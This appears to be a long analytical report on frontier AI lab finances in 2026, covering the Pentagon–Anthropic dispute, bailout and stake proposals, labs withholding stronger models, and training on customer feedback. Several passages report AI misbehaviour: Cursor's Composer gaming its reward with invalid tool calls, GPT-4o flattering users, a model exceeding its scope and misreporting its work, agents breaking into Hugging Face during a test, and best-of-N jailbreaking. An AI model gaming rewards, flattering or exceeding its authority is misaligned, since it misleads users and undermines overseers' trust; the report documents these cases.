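A government that buys AI is also adopting it, so the funding argument still applies to its spending. But one department with a large budget can adopt AI faster than thousands of firms can. American forces already had Claude in classified systems when they reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera. Anthropic told the court that its public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December and January and that it had expected this business to grow to several billion dollars within five years.

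The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over terms. The Pentagon wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to let it use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to a CNBC account in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The designation allows the Pentagon to also bar its contractors from using Claude.

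Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of them, finding that it punished the company for its public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2–1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it, which is true of almost any lab that sells to the government. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

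Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk. He said the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be wider restrictions than the two Anthropic had defended. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic lost some sales because of the dispute, but its research did not visibly slow. Its finance chief estimated in March that the dispute could reduce 2026 revenue by anywhere from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Even a $3 billion loss would be only about 6% of the roughly $50 billion in sales Anthropic is on course to make this year. In May, two months after the designation, investors valued the company at two and a half times its February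 valuation.

Anthropic could refuse because other customers were paying for its research. A lab that relied on the Pentagon for most of its income would have had to choose between keeping its terms of use and funding its next training run. The government's leverage also extends beyond its own purchases. Anthropic warned that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon.

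### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that she regretted it almost at once. That same day, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

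A government loan guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Friar had explained that this would lower borrowing costs and let a company borrow more against its own money, according to Storyboard18. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders might advance $6 billion at 9%, the rate on the notes that may pay for some of Anthropic's Broadcom leases. With one, they might advance $9 billion at 6%, slightly more than the government itself pays on 30-year debt. Interest is $540 million a year in both cases, but the company puts in $1 billion of its own money instead of $4 billion. With the same $4 billion, it could start four data centres, and it would need enough customers to cover four times the interest.

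A government loan guarantee speeds up construction but doesn't replace customers. Because taxpayers bear the lenders' losses if customers never come, lenders have less reason to check whether customers are likely to come.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the country had at least five major frontier companies and if one failed, others would take its place (Dataconomy, 2025). Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not being considered (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres.

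Senator Elizabeth Warren was not convinced by Altman's denial. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she pointed to a letter OpenAI had sent the White House on 27 October, nine days before Friar's remarks. In it, OpenAI asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to provide loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries vital to defence. As Warren read it, those guarantees could support commercial data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

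Nvidia, one of OpenAI's suppliers, has since taken on much of the risk that Friar wanted the government to carry. Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's leases at the Ohio campus. The Department of Energy is leasing out federal land for the site. Nvidia's guarantee is least reliable in a slump, however, because the same fall in demand for AI would hurt its own sales, while a government could still honor its guarantee.

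### Shares for the state

The Trump administration has bought stakes in 41 companies without approval from Congress, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports, citing the Cato Institute. The holdings it lists include chipmakers, mining companies and U.S. Steel but no frontier lab. The largest stake is in Intel. Of the $8.9 billion the government committed to the company, $5.7 billion was grants it had already awarded but not yet paid, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*.

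In September 2026, Trump said he would not nationalise the frontier labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly offered Washington 5% in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. Altman suggested that the leading labs each contribute about 5% to a government-run fund so that the public could share in their growth (Mint, *'Maybe I should do it'*).

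A lab that gave the government a stake would receive no cash. If the government instead bought 5% of OpenAI at its latest valuation, it would pay about $62 billion, enough to cover four months of the company's compute commitments, assuming they were spread evenly to 2030. Fortune (2026) calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", which describes a purchased stake better than a donated one.

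Either kind of stake would give the government a financial reason to help the labs grow and, like other shareholders, to want their sales to rise. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. Holding a stake might also make the government more likely to rescue a lab later.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Only a national project would remove the need for customers altogether. The government would choose the goal, pay for all the work and use the result itself. Supporters of large research programmes often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the moon. The costs below come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for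 Congress.

| | Total cost in 2008 dollars | Peak year | Share of US GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion over 5 years | 1946 | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | $98 billion over 14 years | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | – | 2026 | About 2.3% |

The last row divides the roughly $725 billion the four companies planned to spend in 2026 by a GDP of about $31 trillion, the figure in Waters, *It's Already Happening*. This somewhat overstates the companies' share, because some of their spending goes to ordinary cloud computing or to sites abroad. Even so, private firms are investing a share of GDP several times larger than either programme took at its peak.

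A programme of Apollo's relative size would cost about $124 billion a year today. That is almost five times what Anthropic spends on research compute, and slightly more than its five largest compute contracts will cost each year. It could comfortably fund one leading lab, but probably not two. If a lab's research spending grew 3.8-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, it would exceed the programme's entire budget in about 14 months.

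The Manhattan Project shows how freely a government can spend when it feels threatened. The first estimate was about $148 million, and the project ended up costing $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time. In February 1944, congressional leaders agreed to effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. An AI lab funded this way could advance without selling anything, and the public would lose the early warning that commercial releases provide.

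The Congressional Research Service contrasts the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The government was the customer for the bomb and the moon landing, but new energy technology had to sell on the open market. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed large projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withheld its support. A government that funds general-purpose AI in the hope that businesses will buy it later would be repeating the energy programme, and could likewise withdraw its support. Military AI is more like the bomb, because the government is the customer.

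### What might make a government step in

Officials ruled out a rescue in November 2025, but Sacks's argument that others would replace a failed lab applies only to the failure of one company. What the government would do if investors abandoned all the labs at once remains unclear. In May 2026, after leaving the White House, he wrote that AI had supplied 75% of economic growth in the first quarter, and he has compared stopping AI progress to halting the American economy. Although he was not promising a rescue, a president who believed him would have a strong reason to attempt one.

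Forecasts of a bailout are speculation. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warns of one in 2027 and points to the annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt, which has reached about 13% of the insured amount. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, replies that technology companies are nothing like banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. A Democratic Congress would also be an obstacle from January, because Democrats already want to investigate the government's stakes.

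Government help might also take less visible forms. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use a law professor's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They count a bill the Senate passed in November to ease data centre construction as a covert bailout. Such measures can make data centres cheaper or quicker to build, but a lab still has to pay for its chips.

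A military race has more official backing. The administration sought nearly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, about twice what Anthropic spends on research compute each year. Most of the money would presumably buy drones and other equipment. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, analysts think the bill containing it will probably fail once the new Congress sits, and one wrote that the effort could be cut to a "fraction" of the request.

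Officials have said little about funding a lab that is close to self-improving AI. When Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, but he was talking about managing a dangerous capability, not funding it. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has warned other executives that people who want to nationalise the labs have the momentum, but he does not speak for any government.

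A government convinced that a lab was near self-improving AI would probably care more about controlling the lab than funding it. The lab would also need public money least then, because private investors would be competing to fund it. Its need would be greatest in a crash, but officials have refused to provide public money in that case.

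## Selling one model while keeping a stronger one

Funding from shareholders, parent companies or governments can let a lab's research run ahead of its sales. A lab funded entirely by its customers can also do research beyond what it sells, by selling one model and using a better one for its research. Its revenue would still depend on adoption, but the public could no longer see how far its research had advanced.

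Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that if labs kept their best systems in-house and used them for AI research, people could lose control of those systems, or one company could gain enormous power, before anyone outside noticed. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release.

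### How a lab sells less than its best

One of those interviewees described the most likely method. A lab trains a large model but never sells it, because it costs too much to run and rivals could copy it. The lab then distils it, using its answers to train cheaper models for customers. OpenAI similarly sells smaller, cheaper models alongside a larger one. On 29 September 2026 it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, its largest model on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained the smaller GPT-6 models with methods similar to Astra's, which may or may not include distillation.

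A lab can also sell its best model with tighter safeguards than its own staff work under, or sell it only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic took the first approach in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. On 5 November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to vetted customers.

Labs sometimes hold back effort rather than a model. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) predicts a year or two in which public models do worse than they could on work unrelated to AI research, because the best staff will be improving models' AI research skills instead.

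A lab can still make full use of a model it sells. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore distinguishes internally deployed models, which do privileged work such as AI research whether or not they are on sale, from unreleased models, which only the developer can use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before selling them, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. The research value of a strong model is no reason to withhold it, so a lab gains from withholding one only if selling it would do the lab some harm.

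### The reasons on each side

Selling a large model can use up scarce chips. If OpenAI's prices reflect its costs, a lab that uses 100,000 chips to serve customers an Astra-sized model could answer the same requests with 20,000 chips on a Sol-sized one and give the other 80,000 to its researchers. This matters in a shortage like the one Anthropic had in 2026, but it matters little when chips are easy to buy, because customers who want the larger model pay for the extra chips.

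Selling a model also lets rivals query it and distil it, which means training their own model on its answers. A lab that sells only a smaller model exposes only that model's answers. In November, OpenAI reported more attempts at misuse, including by groups seeking to distil its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Withholding a model from sale doesn't protect it from theft. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, The Indian Express reports.

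OpenAI's *Path to Astra* puts Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Keeping such a model from customers reduces their misuse of it, but the lab's own copy can still cause harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were running inside an OpenAI test.

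Finally, a release shows rivals what is possible. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), concedes that even publishing measurements of internal models gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. He published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

But a lab also has to sell something people want. Anthropic says in its prospectus that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and growing revenue, and most of its sales come from models only a few months old. Investors also watch these releases. OpenAI started selling GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while it was raising money and two days before Anthropic's listing.

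A lab that describes its best model without releasing it also has trouble convincing people. After OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

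### What labs withheld in 2026

| Model | What the lab did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By April, offered it only to selected organisations | Safety |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | In June, sold one model with two sets of safeguards | Safety |
| Research prototype (OpenAI) | Deactivated it after the Hugging Face break-in in July | Never meant for sale |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | Began training it on 28 August, still unreleased on 24 November | Safety |
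| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | In late September, shelved a release planned for October | Safety |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | On 30 September, announced it with restricted access at first | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | On 5 November, released it to a small group of vetted customers | Safety |

In late April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described one of the latest models as so powerful that its maker would not release it to the public, which fits Mythos Preview. About two months later, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the public did get a model from the same line.

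The mathematics model is the longest-running case. By 21 September, 24 days after training began, it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results each took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers get. That much computing would not stop OpenAI from selling access. The company says it is working to release the model responsibly but gives no date.

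OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These failures are both a safety problem and a product fault, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. While reportedly keeping the model for further training, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, began offering GPT-6 to everyone in ChatGPT on 7 October and added the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. For about seven weeks, OpenAI earned money from smaller or older models while it had a newer Astra in-house.

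Google's restricted start for Gemini 4 Argon would fit caution about misuse or a shortage of chips equally well.

None of the labs gave cost or competitive advantage as its reason. That is weak evidence that neither played a part, because a safety delay sounds responsible, while admitting to a chip shortage would worry customers and admitting to a wish to keep a lead would worry governments. Outsiders can't easily check the labs' explanations. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

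OpenAI has been open about having stronger models, however. In February, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an unreleased model's attempts at ten research problems, and the company published more results from unreleased models in May, August and October. The publicity brings OpenAI prestige, and probably recruits and investors, even though it doesn't sell these models.

### The gap between internal use and release

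Labs rarely say when they start using a model, so the gaps below are mostly minimums.

| Model | Earliest sign of internal use or outside testing | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Six months of safety work and revision | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5 | An outside tester had access on 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Published mathematics on 1 August 2026, reportedly from an internal Astra | 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
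| Mathematics model | More than 100 problems resolved by 21 September 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | At least 9 weeks |

The GPT-5 dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, which also quotes two 2025 standards that recommend at least 20 business days (four weeks) for testing. Testing alone could therefore account for the GPT-5 and Astra gaps. The wait for the mathematics model has been more than twice that minimum.

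The gap between the models labs sell and the stronger ones they keep has not clearly grown longer since GPT-4, but it may have widened in capability because models now improve faster. At 14 ECI points a year, a nine-week gap is a little over 2 points. If the pace of progress at the leading labs has doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic, nine weeks is about 5 points.

Pachocki's figures are another way to measure it. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text in material it has not seen. Lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further unforeseen abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

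Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's perplexity graph as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more useful. The measure covers only the first stage of training and misses what later stages add, so customers can't use it to judge how much better the internal model would be.

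The strongest claims come from people inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell. The sources are anonymous, but there is some support for their claim. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, said they had verified it.

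### How long a lead lasts

The leading model is seldom far ahead. By Epoch AI's figures, the median lead is about seven weeks, or about 2 ECI points at a rate of 14 points a year.

According to Epoch AI, downloadable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. That implies a pace of 24 points a year, so either the frontier moved unusually fast in 2026 or big jumps at single releases distort one of the averages. The true lag may also be longer, because *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although outside companies' poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the private result.

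If a lab keeps its best model to itself, the product it sells stays ahead of its closest rivals for roughly seven weeks and ahead of models customers can run themselves for about four months. After that, buyers have little reason to pay a premium for it.

### What holding back costs

A simple model turns these leads into money. Suppose a lab's current product has just taken the lead, and the lab keeps its next model in-house for *H* months. Sales hold up until rivals match the product after *L* months, and then fall short by a fraction *f* of monthly revenue *R*:

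$$\text{Lost revenue} = f\,R\,\max(0,\;H-L)$$

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month. As a rough value for *f*, the table uses OpenAI's shortfall of nearly 20% against its autumn target after it released a disappointing model. The table also includes a harsher case, in which the lab loses half its sales. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Months held back | Rivals match in 7 weeks, 20% lost | Rivals match in 7 weeks, 50% lost | Rivals match in 4 months, 20% lost | Rivals match in 4 months, 50% lost |
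|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 29.4 | 9.0 | 22.6 |

Holding a model back for a month costs nothing, and holding it back for three months costs at most $4 billion. In the mildest seven-week case, six months costs $5 billion in sales. If serving and selling took the same share of sales as at Anthropic, about $3.2 billion of that would have been left for research and other costs. Anthropic spends roughly $2.2 billion a month on research compute, so the lab would give up about a month and a half of research compute at that rate.

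These loss estimates are probably too low. They leave out the extra sales that the better model would have brought, and customers who switch may not come back. But large firms take time to change supplier, which would reduce the losses, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter even though, as Mowshowitz notes, users disliked several of its models.

The lead *L* also depends on what rivals do with their own best models. If all the leading labs held back together, the only better models customers could switch to would be open-weight ones, and in the mildest case the cost of a six-month hold would fall from $5 billion to $2.3 billion. Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor their models well enough. Such limits would make holding back cheaper for every lab, including one that did it for secrecy, but any lab that broke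 them would benefit. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone.

### Strategy or delay?

Keeping the best model in-house makes commercial sense when selling it would take scarce chips from research or help rivals copy it, and when the lab can keep its product competitive without it. A lab a year ahead could release just enough each quarter to beat its rivals' products. A lab with a seven-week lead can hold back little before customers notice. Withholding a model also slows followers who depend on copying more than it slows the closest rivals, who are building similar models themselves.

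Most of the 2026 cases look like delayed releases. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6.2 within two months, and Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Fable 5 in about the same time. The exception is the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI called an "internal-only research prototype" that it never intended to release, according to Gizmodo. This case shows that labs do build strong models they have no plan to sell. It is still unclear whether the mathematics model will be released.

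Mills reports that people at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, though neither has announced such a decision. One option would be to let outsiders benefit from the strongest models only through products for enterprise work, science and mathematics. A lab that did this would still need customers, but they would be buying the model's results rather than access to the model. Outsiders could not test the model directly, and rivals would find it much harder to copy.

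## What labs learn from their customers' use

A lab that sold only its model's results would lose deployment feedback, meaning the data, ratings, failures and new kinds of task that come from customers using the model. If a lab can't get these elsewhere, it needs customers who use its model, even when someone else pays for its compute.

Labs use much of this feedback to train models through reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Customers can supply the tasks, the scores or both.

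### Edits that programmers accept or reject

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described in unusual detail how it trains on live use. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can press a key to accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

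They give a simplified example of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to stay silent when it is more than 75% likely to be wrong.

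The method trains on programmers' reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%. Together, these changes mean that programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. The training mostly taught Tab when not to make a suggestion. Users value that, but it doesn't enable Tab to write harder code.

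Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

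Those gains are modest, and Composer is trained mainly in simulated coding environments. A computer is easy to simulate, but the programmer giving the instructions is much harder, so live use mainly adds knowledge of what programmers want.

A model can also exploit flaws in how a company scores live use. Cursor at first discarded cases in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it wasn't penalized for them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both flaws. Jackson and colleagues argue that companies can catch such cheating more easily in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they wanted.

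### Ratings and the flattering ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in a GPT-4o update together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

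An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the blunt answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the users' ratings haven't changed.

The update did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, and users in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

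In its first statement on GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback (reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks any training on thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong (*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). Users' ratings made this model worse, but within two days wide use also exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed.

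### Long tasks, rare failures and customers' own tests

Programmers usually respond to a Composer edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between user responses, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. A programmer who used to judge 50 edits in an afternoon might judge one completed feature instead, and the company would then have to work out which of the agent's steps led to that judgment.

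The record of a long task is useful even without a score because it contains the steps of the work as well as the result. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects the "entire economy" to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI systems training on recordings of professionals at work.

Some failures are too rare for a lab to find before release. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it about nine times out of ten. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times in that day. Some misuse also can't be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work.

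Wide use also shows a lab what people want a model for. After the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen much less of a year earlier.

Some customers write their own tests, which can be closer to real work than a lab's. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, imitates the terse instructions that programmers actually give, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The financial technology company FIS tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems, which Anthropic could not easily copy. But testers can also refuse, as the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning benchmarks, did when it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions.

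### What labs may keep and train on

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that almost all models train on public data, which is close to saturation, and that developers also use their own users' data. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default. That month it changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users unless they switched the setting off, and keep that data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

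Business customers have more protection. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. Some businesses had also arranged zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made an exception for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and similar models, and began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to detect misuse. It said it would not train on them. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic admitted in a report that the rule would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

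Anthropic's prospectus also discusses the data retention issue, according to Mowshowitz, who lists it among the reasons for the weak third quarter.

On 23 November, Anthropic began rolling out a system that lets businesses keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of attack. If it finds any, the customer gets the details, while Anthropic gets an alert but can't read the conversations. OpenAI is testing a stricter arrangement that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. Competition for business customers may therefore leave labs less able to learn from them.

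Anthropic therefore gets its revenue and its training data largely from different customers. Its larger customers, presumably nearly all businesses, bring in about three-quarters of its revenue, while its smaller customers probably supply most of the chats it can train on.

### What one more record is worth

The value of extra data depends on how much a lab already has. Suppose a model's failure rate at a task halves with every tenfold increase in the lab's records of people or AI systems doing that task. The table shows what another 10,000 records would add.

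| Records the lab has | Failure rate | Failure rate with 10,000 more records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 8.1% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 2.49% |

Having 10,000 records of customer use halves a model's failures on a new task but makes almost no difference on a familiar one. A lab could therefore lose many of its customers for a familiar task with little effect on how well its model performs that task.

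Long tasks are an exception, because small errors add up. If a task has 50 steps, each step fails 2.5% of the time and a single failure ruins the result, the model succeeds 28% of the time. Halving the failure rate would raise that to 53%, but under the same assumption would take nine million more records.

Farboodi and colleagues model the same process for a whole economy. In their model, doing a task also produces data that makes AI better at it. The outcome depends on two quantities. The first, *η*, is the percentage by which AI's productivity at a task rises when the data on that task grows by 1%. The second, *σ*, measures how readily buyers shift towards a task as it gets cheaper.

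Suppose one task has twice as much data as another and *η* is 0.3, so that ten times as much data doubles AI's productivity at a task. AI is then about 1.23 times as productive at the first task as at the second. If *σ* is 2, the economy produces about 1.5 times as much of the first task, which therefore gets about 1.5 times as much new data. That is less than the existing ratio of 2 to 1, so the relative gap narrows. If *σ* is 4, the first task gets about 2.3 times as much new data, and the relative gap widens.

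AI eventually takes over all tasks if *σ* is at most 1/*η*, or about 3.3 in this example. If *σ* is higher, data can pile up in a few tasks while people keep doing the rest. Progress toward full automation still slows eventually if the capital stock stays fixed, because each halving of people's share of tasks takes longer than the one before.

Data from one task can also help with others. If such links connect all tasks, even indirectly, full automation follows in the long run regardless of *σ*. But if the links are weak, a data-rich "core" of the economy can automate long before the rest. Coding looks like such a core today. In the model, though, people's own work produces data, so a lab could buy records of other kinds of work from firms that have adopted no AI.

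Data might also protect a lab from competitors. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, and learning within a user, where the product gets better for the customer who supplied the data. Diminishing returns weaken the advantage from learning across users. In the table's example, a rival with half a million records would have a failure rate of 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the lab with a million. Learning within a user is harder for a rival to match, because a customer who switches has to start again. Cursor is exploring this kind of learning by tailoring Composer to particular organisations.

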